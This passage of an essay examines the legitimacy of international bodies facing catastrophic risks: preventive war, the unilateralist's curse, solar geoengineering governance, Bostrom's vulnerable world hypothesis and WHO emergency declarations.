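The Charter requires very little by comparison. A state that uses force in self-defence must report to the Council, but it writes the report itself, and Article 51 sets no penalty if the report is false. *The Preventive Use of Force* suggests that attackers could place assets in escrow before the war to make the paper's proposed penalties work, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. The Council could also decide beforehand to treat votes on the reviewers' findings as procedural, so that nine members could adopt them without a veto. A permanent member could still refuse to agree to this arrangement, but once it had agreed, it could not withdraw because the findings went against it.

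A deposit would deter some attacks, though it would deter frightened governments least. Suppose an attack costs a government 20 and saves it 100 if its rival really is building a weapon. Without a deposit, the government gains on average from attacking if it thinks the weapon is more than 20% likely to exist. If it would lose a deposit of 60 when no weapon turned up, that threshold rises to 50%. But if the weapon could destroy the whole country, so that the attack would save it 1,000, the same deposit raises the threshold only from 2% to about 7.5%. Raising it to 50% would take a deposit of 960.

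Hindsight is also a problem. If a 10% chance of catastrophe were enough to justify an attack, the attackers would find nothing in nine out of ten justified attacks. Reviewers would therefore have to judge the evidence the attackers had at the time, and the proposal does ask them to consider whether an attack was reasonable. Opponents are harder to hold to account. If they stop an attack, nobody may know whether they were right until the danger passes or kills people, by which time a fine would be of little use.

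*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputes, on moral grounds, the proposal's argument that preventive force may sometimes be justified. Even perfect reviews would not explain why a state that has not yet attacked anyone should be liable to be attacked. Buchanan and Keohane compare the case to criminal conspiracy, which the law punishes before the conspirators commit the planned crime. But conspirators have agreed on a crime, while a government may build a dangerous weapon out of fear, and the people an attack would kill may have agreed to nothing. Banta (2018) grouped the proposal with a similar one by the political scientist Michael Doyle as "cosmopolitan preventive war", since both start from the equal moral worth of all people, a premise that makes the deaths caused by an attack harder to justify.

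### Does the fallback restore rule by the powerful?

A coalition of democracies would not have to do what its strongest member wanted. Democracies split over Iraq in 2003, so the United States might have failed to win the coalition's approval too, depending on the voting rule and who chose the members. The United States would also have had to put up a deposit and accept a review, which it did not have to do when it invaded without the Security Council's approval.

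For countries outside the coalition, however, the fallback would look much like rule by the powerful. Only strong states can carry out preventive attacks, and they rarely dare to attack one another, so the targets would nearly always be weak. The people of those countries would have no vote in the coalition's decision, and the review that gives them some protection would come only after the attack. Buchanan and Keohane later observed that democracies tend to be rich and to neglect the interests of foreigners, which is a strong argument against their own fallback.

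The fallback could also make a larger war more likely. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the Security Council's veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, which cuts the power before the wiring catches fire. He thought the Council ought to be unable to act when the great powers were in sharp conflict. If a coalition bypassed a Russian or Chinese veto to attack an ally of the vetoing country, it might prevent one catastrophe but start a war with Russia or China.

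By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had turned against using a democratic coalition to authorise humanitarian intervention. They feared that Russia and China would see it as a hostile alliance and stop cooperating on other problems. They preferred to let a fragile democracy name, in advance, the states that could intervene if it was overthrown by force. A government with a secret weapons programme would be very unlikely to issue such an invitation. But governments might accept penalties in a treaty before they knew who would break it, as Baruch had hoped in 1946.

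### Raz, the democrats and the functional view

Other theories of legitimacy differ on whether a procedure can stay legitimate if it will predictably fail to avert a catastrophe, and on whether success can excuse leaving people out of the decision.

Raz's test, which philosophers call the normal justification thesis, depends on whether obedience leads to better decisions, so an authority can pass it and still make mistakes. Suppose governments deciding separately would get the response to a danger wrong half the time, and a common body 30% of the time. The governments would do better to obey the body, even knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. If it were wrong 60% of the time, it would have no authority over them on that subject, however fair its votes.

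The test applies separately to each state and subject. A country with its own satellites and laboratories may do better by relying on its own judgement, while a neighbour without them would do worse. The strongest states would then often owe the least obedience. This is less of a problem where the danger comes from governments interfering with each other's efforts. Two separate missions to deflect the same asteroid could ruin each other, so even the best-informed government might do better under a common plan.

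The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Buchanan's defence of international human rights committees resembles Raz's reasoning. Even democracies sometimes fail to protect the rights in their own constitutions, so a government that regularly answers an outside committee may treat its citizens better than one that judges itself. A similar argument could support outside inspection of dangerous laboratories.

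Raz's test does not require that the people affected have a vote, so an institution's success can largely excuse excluding them from its decisions. However, his theory justifies an authority only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Preventing millions of deaths seems to meet that condition, but choosing which of two countries should bear the remaining risk may not.

Democratic theorists think that people who disagree have a claim to be treated as equals, and that good results cannot make up for denying it. David Held argued that democratic control must follow decisions to the global level, while national and local governments keep the matters they can handle. On such views, a voting body can make serious mistakes and remain legitimate, as national parliaments do. But voters could not correct a mistake that caused human extinction, as they can correct a mistake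 about a tax at the next election, and future generations, who would lose most from extinction, cannot vote.

Christiano's version requires fair negotiation among representative states, and it also requires that institutions do not systematically undermine basic human interests. A body that repeatedly blocked the only workable defence against a threat of mass death would probably fail the second condition. On his view, exclusion still wrongs those excluded, even if they survive because of it. A state that saved everyone by acting alone might deserve thanks, and perhaps forgiveness, but it would not gain any right to decide the next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his principle implies the present international system has only limited legitimacy, since few states negotiate on fair terms and many are unrepresentative.

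Other theorists think the standard should vary with what an institution does. A network of astronomers that issues warnings needs to be accurate and honest, but few people would expect it to hold elections. A court needs impartiality above all. A body that decides where the risk of an impact should fall needs to represent the people who might be hit. On this view, good results can justify excluding people from technical work but not from decisions about who bears the danger. Buchanan has argued that many international bodies need less justification than a state does because they mostly give permission and leave enforcement to others. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that these bodies' decisions can greatly affect people's lives whoever enforces them.

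The functional view is hard to apply because people disagree about what an institution is for. The Council's deadlock over Kosovo was tolerable if the Council exists to stop great powers from fighting each other, as Claude thought, but a failure if it exists to protect people from mass killing. A body that could never act against the danger it was created to prevent would be hard to defend on any of these theories, but its members could avoid that criticism by describing its purpose more modestly.

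### What people respond to

Philosophers' standards may have little to do with what ordinary people look for in an institution. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports an online survey experiment run in late 2016 with 1,586 Germans, 1,393 Americans, 1,384 South Africans and 1,358 Filipinos. Participants rated their confidence, from 0 to 10, in the United Nations on military conflicts, the United Nations on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund. Most first read a sentence praising one feature of the institution, such as holding its meetings in public, while a control group read nothing. The table shows how much each kind of praise raised average confidence.

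| Quality | Procedure | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Transparent decisions: 0.425 | Better democracy within countries: 0.528 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decisions: 0.460 | Effective problem-solving: 0.368 |
| Fair | Equal say: 0.256 | Equal sharing of benefits: 0.383 |

All six effects were statistically significant, so both procedure and performance seem to matter. The effects were small, at most about a twentieth of the scale, though they came from a single sentence. The results differed by subject. For the International Monetary Fund, everything except an equal say raised confidence significantly. For military conflict, only the two democratic qualities did, and for climate change none did. The samples for each subject were smaller and could have been too small to detect a modest effect, so these results don't show that people don't care whether the United Nations solves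 conflicts.

The experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues did not ask people to choose between fairness and success, so someone who likes both open meetings and quick decisions may still give up the meetings when a disaster is near. The experiment also measured confidence, which is related to but distinct from a belief in the right to rule.

*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports a survey about a much stronger institution, a world government. Between 2018 and 2021, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed 41,968 people in 17 countries with more than half of the world's population, including China, India, Russia and the United States. Each participant read about one version of a world government. Some versions promised free elections or other ways for citizens to take part. Others limited the government to global issues, such as climate change and peace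 or the COVID-19 pandemic, and left everything else to national governments. The table shows the share who supported each version.

| Version of world government | Countries weighted equally | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details given | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited to issues like COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
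| Democratic and limited to issues like COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

This is far more support than most writers on world government had assumed. It doesn't seem to come from anger at existing institutions. In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim used surveys of about 42,000 people in 17 countries and found that most did not think global governance was highly undemocratic.

Support for a world government was generally higher in poorer, less free and less powerful countries. Between 75% and 82% of people in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary backed a democratic world government limited to global issues, but only 56% did in Russia. In the United States, 55% opposed it, and 70% opposed a world government when given no details about it. The American figures are less certain than the others because nearly a third of participants there did not answer. Americans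 have, however, supported similar ideas in surveys that used different words, such as "global democracy".

Ghassim and Pauli asked participants about the idea of a world government without mentioning its possible drawbacks. For example, they did not say that it might raise taxes, inspect military sites or outvote the participant's own country on a matter of survival. The 1946 plan for atomic energy had broad support until governments had to decide who would give up what, and public support for world government might shrink in the same way. Even if it did not, a world government would have the least support in the United States, the country whose consent it would probably need most.

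## 2007 to 2019: when one state acting alone does harm

For some global dangers, one capable country can protect everyone without a world government or a treaty. A global public good is a benefit that reaches every country, including those that did nothing to provide it. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted these goods by whose effort determines the result.

Barrett calls a task that needs only one success a single best effort. Deflecting an asteroid is the standard example, and Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* argues that one country would have reason enough to pay for it alone. A review of *Why Cooperate?* is less confident, because each capable government would rather have another pay. Both can be right, depending on the cost. If two states could each do the job but can't coordinate, then in the usual game-theoretic solution each acts just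 often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting. If the mission costs 1% of what each would lose in the impact, the chance that neither acts is about 1 in 10,000. If it costs half, the chance is 1 in 4.

Other protections depend on the country that does the least. Smallpox disappeared only because every country eliminated it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. No rich country could have eradicated the disease by vaccinating only its own people, but rich countries could help pay for vaccination elsewhere. They had good reason to, since the whole campaign cost about $300 million and now saves the world more than $1 billion a year. They still needed poorer governments to let the vaccinators in.

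Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all states. Suppose 100 similar states could each spend 1 on cutting emissions, and each state's cut is worth 0.05 to every state. If all of them act, each spends 1 and gains 5. But each state gets back only 0.05 from its own cut, so it is better off by 0.95 if it doesn't act, whatever the others do. *International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999) explained that without central enforcement, states may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all of them.

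### The Montreal Protocol

A treaty can sometimes change these incentives. According to teaching slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021), Barrett contrasts the failure to limit greenhouse gases with two successes, the eradication of smallpox and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In the Protocol, states agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons, which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

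The United States had reason to cut its own use of ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country followed. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that doing so would cost about $21 billion and bring Americans more than $1 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. But the cuts would have achieved much less if factories had moved abroad.

The Protocol therefore barred its members from trading the chemicals with countries outside it, and later from buying products that contained them. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 states, each state outside the treaty loses trade worth 0.02 for every state inside. Once 48 states have joined, a state outside loses 0.96, which is more than the 0.95 it saves by staying out, so the rest want to join too. The Protocol's drafters made sure that it would start with enough members for this to work by having it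 take effect only after eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

China and India refused to join in 1987 despite the Protocol's trade measures and the ten extra years it gave developing countries to comply. In 1990 its members added a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, starting with $160 million and promising another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

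A country that joins to avoid losing trade has not consented entirely freely. In return, the Protocol gives poorer members unusual power. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. A two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered and binds every member, but it must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. This double majority protects large groups from the kind of permanent hostile majority that Gromyko feared, though it would not have protected a single state such as the Soviet Union. In practice, members have always decided by consensus. The same methods would be harder to use against carbon dioxide, because almost every traded product takes energy to make and few substitutes are as cheap as those for chlorofluorocarbons.

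### The unilateralist's curse

Payments and trade measures got states to do something they would otherwise have left to others. Barrett also discussed mutual restraint, where the aim is to stop states from doing something. One state, possibly with good intentions, can undo the restraint of all the others.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a drastic step alone. Each member judges the step separately and sometimes makes a mistake. A harmful step will still happen if even one member overrates it badly enough, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits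 would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose five states are each considering a harmful act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so if any state may act alone, the harmful act happens 41% of the time. Under majority rule, at least three states must make the mistake, which happens 0.9% of the time. The table compares these rules with stricter ones, and also shows how often each rule allows a good act that each state has a 90% chance of supporting.

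| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state may act | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.05% | 92% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates harmful acts but also blocks 41% of good ones. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the same problem in reverse, with the Security Council veto as a leading example. Requiring four states to agree, rather than a majority of three, prevents about one more harmful act in 120 but blocks about one more good act in 14. If states consider both kinds of act equally often, the stricter rule is better only when a harmful act does at least roughly nine times as much damage as a good act would prevent.

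In one model, states estimate an act's value with random errors. If the act does harm equal to the typical size of those errors, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four states will go ahead. A careful state can allow for this, even if it can't talk to the others, by asking how good the act is likely to be if every other state has considered it and declined. It should then go ahead only if its own estimate clears a higher bar. In one version of the model, the best bar for four states is one standard error above zero.

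Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should be less willing to act or block others alone, until the bias disappears. States could follow it by sharing their evidence, raising their own threshold for acting, or deferring to the group. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because only one person's mistakes would matter. In the example of the five states, this rule would cut the chance of the harmful act from 41% to 10%. A majority vote would reduce it further and is more likely to be accepted.

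### Shared mistakes, selfish vetoes and mavericks

The figures for majority rule hold only if states make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same climate model, and it was wrong 10% of the time, the harmful act would go ahead 10% of the time under every rule in the table. If they relied on the shared model half the time and their own judgment otherwise, the harmful act would go ahead 25% of the time when any state could act, and 5% under majority rule. In 2003, for example, it would have been a mistake to count French and German suspicions about Iraq's weapons as separate confirmation of American ones, whereas the inspectors provided a different kind of evidence.

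States also block good acts for selfish reasons. Suppose one of the five states votes against half of the good acts it would otherwise support, to win an unrelated concession. Under unanimity, the share of good acts that go ahead falls from 59% to 30%, but under majority rule it falls only from 99% to 97%. This is a strong case against vetoes when everyone would benefit from the act. But three states might vote for something that helps them and ruins a fourth, which would then have good reason to want a veto.

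It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest starting with the states able to act, because they are usually easy to identify. They admit this may skew the result, since a state that thought a technology dangerous may never have built it and so would have no vote on its use. Millions of people who would bear the consequences may have no say either. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a state that plans to act whatever the result should get a vote, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own.

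A different objection comes from history. Scientists, reformers and whistleblowers have often done good by defying nearly everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes up their concession that the record may favour people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies were often too hostile to dissent, so a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. For catastrophic risks, a stronger answer is that no number of successes would make up for a mistake that killed most of humanity. Societies could gain from many mavericks because most of their mistakes did limited damage, so a large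 number of good leaks or inventions could make up for the bad ones.

### The free driver

The unilateralist's curse comes from errors of judgment. A related problem arises when states all judge correctly but want different things. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman explained this problem through solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. The best-known method would use aircraft to spread fine particles in the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the average global temperature fell by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

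Cutting greenhouse gases is expensive, so states are tempted to be free riders and leave the work to others. Weitzman cites an estimate of around $8 billion a year for offsetting this century's expected warming with particles that reflect sunlight. Many governments could afford that, so a country suffering badly from heat might become what Weitzman calls a free driver and cool the whole planet to suit itself. If others can't easily reverse the cooling, the state that wants the most sets the amount for everyone.

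Suppose five states would ideally like 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. If each may act alone, the fifth state cools the planet by 1.5 degrees, which is more than the others want, and they cannot stop it. Under majority rule, cooling stops at 0.5 degrees, the median preference, because three states support any increase up to that point and only two want more. Under consensus, the first state can block any cooling.

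Weitzman thought too much cooling was probably riskier than too little, and suggested counting each degree of excess three times as heavily as each degree of shortfall. He proved that total loss is then lowest under a voting rule that requires three-quarters of the votes to increase cooling but only a quarter to reduce it. In the example, four of the five states would support going from 0 to 0.3 degrees, but only three would support going further, so cooling stops at 0.3. The table shows the total distance between each outcome and what the five states want, first with excess and shortfall counted equally and then with excess counted three times.

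| Rule | Cooling | Total loss, errors counted equally | Total loss, excess counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Three-quarters majority | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Simple majority | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Any state may act | 1.5 | 4.4 | 13.2 |

Letting any state act is the worst rule in both columns. If excess is three times as bad as shortfall, even a complete ban does better than a simple majority vote. The ranking of the other rules depends on a judgment about risk that states would have to make together. Weitzman hoped they could agree on it before any of them knew whether they would want cooling.

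He imagined a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive to carry out its decisions and penalise violations, and a court to settle disputes, and he called the proposal naive. The mathematics also requires every state to weigh excess and shortfall in the same way. The task might be easier than cutting emissions in one respect, because states would not have to agree on how to divide a large bill. But the assembly would still have to stop the free driver, and if that were a great power, it would face Waltz's question of who could enforce a decision against such a state.

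### Could one country really do it?

In 2024 Harvard's Salata Institute said that low cost and technical simplicity might let one country deploy particles alone, and warned of instability or even conflict. But in November 2026 the institute reported new research which concluded that rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature (*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*).

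The political obstacles are larger than one would expect from the price. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a state would have to keep its aircraft flying for decades. Other states would notice and have plenty of time to impose sanctions, threaten the airfields or release gases that warm the planet. A small country could hardly resist such pressures. The political scientist Joshua Horton argued in 2011 that they would push states towards cooperation.

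The United States or China could resist them better, and a few strong states acting together could resist them better still. In a 2013 modelling study, Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira found that a coalition strong enough to act would have an incentive to exclude other countries so that it could set the temperature to suit its members. This makes a lone rogue state a less likely danger than a powerful group that calls itself international. Once such a group had been masking a good deal of warming for years, opponents who made it stop would also risk a sudden jump in temperature, known as termination shock.

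### Rules and companies, to late 2026

Rhodes and Kemp list solar geoengineering among the dangers that international law largely or completely neglects. A 1976 treaty forbids hostile changes to the environment, but a state that cooled the planet would say it was helping. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to discourage geoengineering, except in small studies. The decision isn't binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. In February 2024 Switzerland asked the United Nations Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on the subject. Some governments, many of them African, wanted the Assembly to oppose any use of the technology, while others wanted more research, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal. *Go ahead and alter the atmosphere, no one's going to stop you*, by Justine Calma, reported the failure of this attempt to set tougher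 ground rules.

Opponents have had more success in stopping research. In 2021 Harvard scientists planned to test equipment on a balloon over northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Tennessee banned geoengineering that year and Florida followed in 2025. In *Engineering our Planet*, Michael Thompson (2026) of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG) argues that research without legitimacy will keep producing backlash and bans, and that the people most affected should help decide what scientists study and who controls it.

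In February 2026 DSG and three partners announced a platform for governing this research, including a charter that institutions could adopt. NRDC's *Global Partners Announce New Platform to Put Research Governance Principles into Practice* says that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the largest public funder in the field, would work towards being the first to adopt the charter. DSG's *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance platform* gives the weakening of multilateral cooperation as one reason to start now. The platform is voluntary, so it can make careful researchers easier to trust, but it can't restrain a free driver.

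Private companies have moved faster than governments. Make Sunsets, an American startup founded in 2022, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to the public. After it launched balloons from Mexico, the Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports that the company was still operating in December 2026, with $527,318 in cash and $10,328 in revenue for November. A serious cooling programme costing $10 billion a year would spend that much cash in about half an hour. Make Sunsets is therefore too small to threaten the climate, but it showed that a company could start releasing sulphur dioxide before anyone had decided whether to allow it.

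The $10 billion figure comes from Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company. Jamie Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that it wants governments as its customers. Stardust is developing particles of silica and calcium carbonate, the main mineral in eggshells. The company estimates that a million tonnes a year would cool the planet by about half a degree, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026). David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher at the University of Chicago, told CNN that the company greatly exaggerates its confidence that its particles are safer than sulphur. He added that secret technology and a profit motive conflict with the openness that would make such research legitimate. Chukwumerije Okereke of the University of Bristol worried that a few countries might authorise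 a change that affects everyone.

Stardust leaves the decision to governments, which is better than launching without asking. But it would sell them particles, aircraft systems and monitoring that they would otherwise have to develop themselves, so more states would be able to act. By the reasoning of Bostrom and colleagues, this raises the risk of a mistaken deployment even if every customer means well. If each state able to act has an independent 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 41% with five such states and 88% with twenty.

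### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Only governments and very large organisations could carry out geoengineering. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a technology gave similar power to almost anyone. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery instead of uranium or plutonium, which take a large industry to produce.

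Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Bostrom says it would be unreasonable to feel sure that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

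He describes several ways a technology could be a black ball. It could make mass destruction easy for small groups, or give a powerful state an incentive to strike first. It could give millions of people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to great damage, as in a much worse form of global warming. Or it could carry a hidden danger that nobody notices until it is too late.

The remedy depends on the kind of danger. If each state fears that a rival will strike first, better domestic policing won't help, and Bostrom argues that only effective global governance could reliably prevent an attack. If individuals can cause the disaster, every state has to stop its own citizens, because a single state that refused could let a pandemic start. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million might be impossible to deter, which would be at least 8,000 people in a world of eight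 billion. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99.9% of them, at least eight cities would still be destroyed.

To illustrate how states might do better, he imagines a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also argues that waiting for a clear danger could be fatal, because building such a system or negotiating a strong international institution would take years, and a discovery published on the internet might leave only days or hours to act.

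In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022), Catherine Brewer questions whether so many people want to cause a global catastrophe. The number matters a great deal because if only one person in a billion did, police would have to find about eight people, and careful control of a few materials might be enough. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making such scenarios more likely and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as closer supervision of biology laboratories and of the companies that make DNA.

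### When the protector is the danger

Bostrom's argument supports a capacity to act, whoever holds it. He says that, under his hypothesis, one superpower could provide that capacity if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Like the realists' arguments, this leaves open whether that superpower would have any right to decide.

Bostrom also accepts that the remedy could be a disaster. A world government captured by a harmful ideology or a special interest might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and constant surveillance could protect a tyranny from revolt. He sets these dangers aside to examine the benefits, and doesn't decide which are greater.

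In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the harms need more weight. In a later version (2024), they warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to tighten their control, and argue that human extinction would be the best excuse for doing so. Their main precedent is the nuclear age, when fear of sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to start a nuclear war and to keep information about its weapons secret. They also cite a study which found that, after adjusting for severity, natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers. That finding may not apply to deliberate attacks, which governments can sometimes prevent.

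Cremer and Kemp add that the likeliest creators of dangerous technologies include powerful states, military industries and large technology firms. These groups would also control the surveillance, so watching the public would not restrain them. Cremer and Kemp would rather halt dangerous technologies, and cite the 1976 treaty on environmental warfare, which seems to have curbed military research on changing the weather. They want citizens' assemblies to approve the measures that experts recommend, because large and varied groups make fewer mistakes and because the public would bear the risk. The unilateralist's curse gives some support to the first reason, provided the group's members don't all share the same error.

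Their criticism is partly unfair to Bostrom, who presents his surveillance system as a response to a danger that may not exist. A ban also needs enforcement. The convention against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing it in 1972. If a black ball required only common materials, a ban without close surveillance would not stop anyone determined to ignore it.

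The disagreement depends on how bad people think permanent tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe a world authority would prevent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose a strong authority would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% and bring a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority is worth having, since it cuts the total danger from 10% to 7%. It stops being worth having if tyranny is more than 1.6 times as bad as devastation. Some people would judge tyranny to be that much worse, because survivors could rebuild after losing 15% of the population, while a tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end. If the danger is extinction instead, nobody could rebuild, and the argument for the authority becomes much stronger.

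Bostrom suggests designing the surveillance system so that it works only when several independent parties give permission. That would make abuse harder but bring back the problem of unanimity. If five parties each independently recognised 90% of real emergencies, all five would agree to act in only 59% of them.

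## 2007 to 2026: pandemics and asteroids

Governments have avoided creating an over-powerful protector against pandemics and asteroids by giving international bodies almost no power to command. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can declare that a disease threatens the world, and a network of astronomers can announce that an asteroid may hit Earth. Both can advise states, which then decide what to do.

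### Who declares a health emergency

The International Health Regulations are the WHO's rules for outbreaks. An older version covered only a few diseases, such as cholera and plague. It was of little use when China concealed the early spread of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, in the winter of 2002 to 2003. States adopted a much broader version on 23 May 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* from Bahrain's Ministry of Health. It covers any event that could spread disease across borders and has 197 parties.

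A government must assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours. If the outbreak could become an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within a day of that assessment. It must also maintain basic defences such as laboratories and disease surveillance. The WHO may act on news reports or messages from doctors before a government comes forward. It may ask the government to confirm them, and it may tell other states if the government refuses to cooperate.

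The Director-General of the WHO decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General consults the affected state and a committee of experts but can overrule both. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, although nine members of the committee opposed a declaration and six supported one.

A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations to states. The current text of the Regulations defines these as "non-binding advice" (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024). A state that turns travellers away against this advice must explain its reasons to the WHO, but nobody can punish it for failing to do so. The WHO therefore has considerable theoretical authority about diseases but very little practical authority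 over states.

### The declarations of 2009, 2014 and 2020

The WHO declared its first public health emergency of international concern on 25 April 2009, ten days after American scientists identified a new influenza virus, H1N1. It advised against closing borders and said that properly cooked pork was safe. About twenty countries banned pork imports anyway, several Latin American governments suspended flights from Mexico, and China quarantined healthy Mexican travellers. In June the WHO announced a pandemic, which activated contracts that committed governments to buying vaccine. The virus proved mild for most people, and critics accused the WHO of serving the drug companies. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, and some of its influenza advisers had taken money from manufacturers. An outside review in 2011 found no wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy.

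The WHO was much slower in 2014. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March, but Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency only on 8 August, after almost 1,000 people had died in West Africa. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that senior officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. The WHO again advised against general travel bans, but the researchers Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare later counted 58 of 196 countries that had exceeded or disregarded its travel advice. Australia and Canada, for example, stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries. In September the Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security and urged states to lift their restrictions, but did not order them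 to.

Another declaration in 2014, on polio, had better results. The WHO asked Pakistan to ensure that departing travellers were vaccinated, and Pakistan began requiring certificates within a month. Pakistan had a reason to comply besides respect for the WHO, since India had already started requiring proof of vaccination from people arriving from Pakistan.

In January 2020 the committee on COVID-19 split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It met again a week later and agreed to recommend it, and Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had confirmed 98 cases. An independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, concluded that most governments then wasted February by waiting. Governments acted sooner on travel, against the WHO's advice. From 2 February the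 United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, and by late April every country had some restriction on travel. The WHO estimates that the pandemic killed 20 million people, according to NDTV's *China Announces Candidate For WHO Chief*.

Governments were sometimes right to ignore the travel advice. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that China's ban on travel from Wuhan, where the outbreak began, cut cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. New Zealand closed its borders and largely kept the virus out for more than a year. By Raz's test, a government with good evidence of its own about border closures had little reason to defer to the WHO about them.

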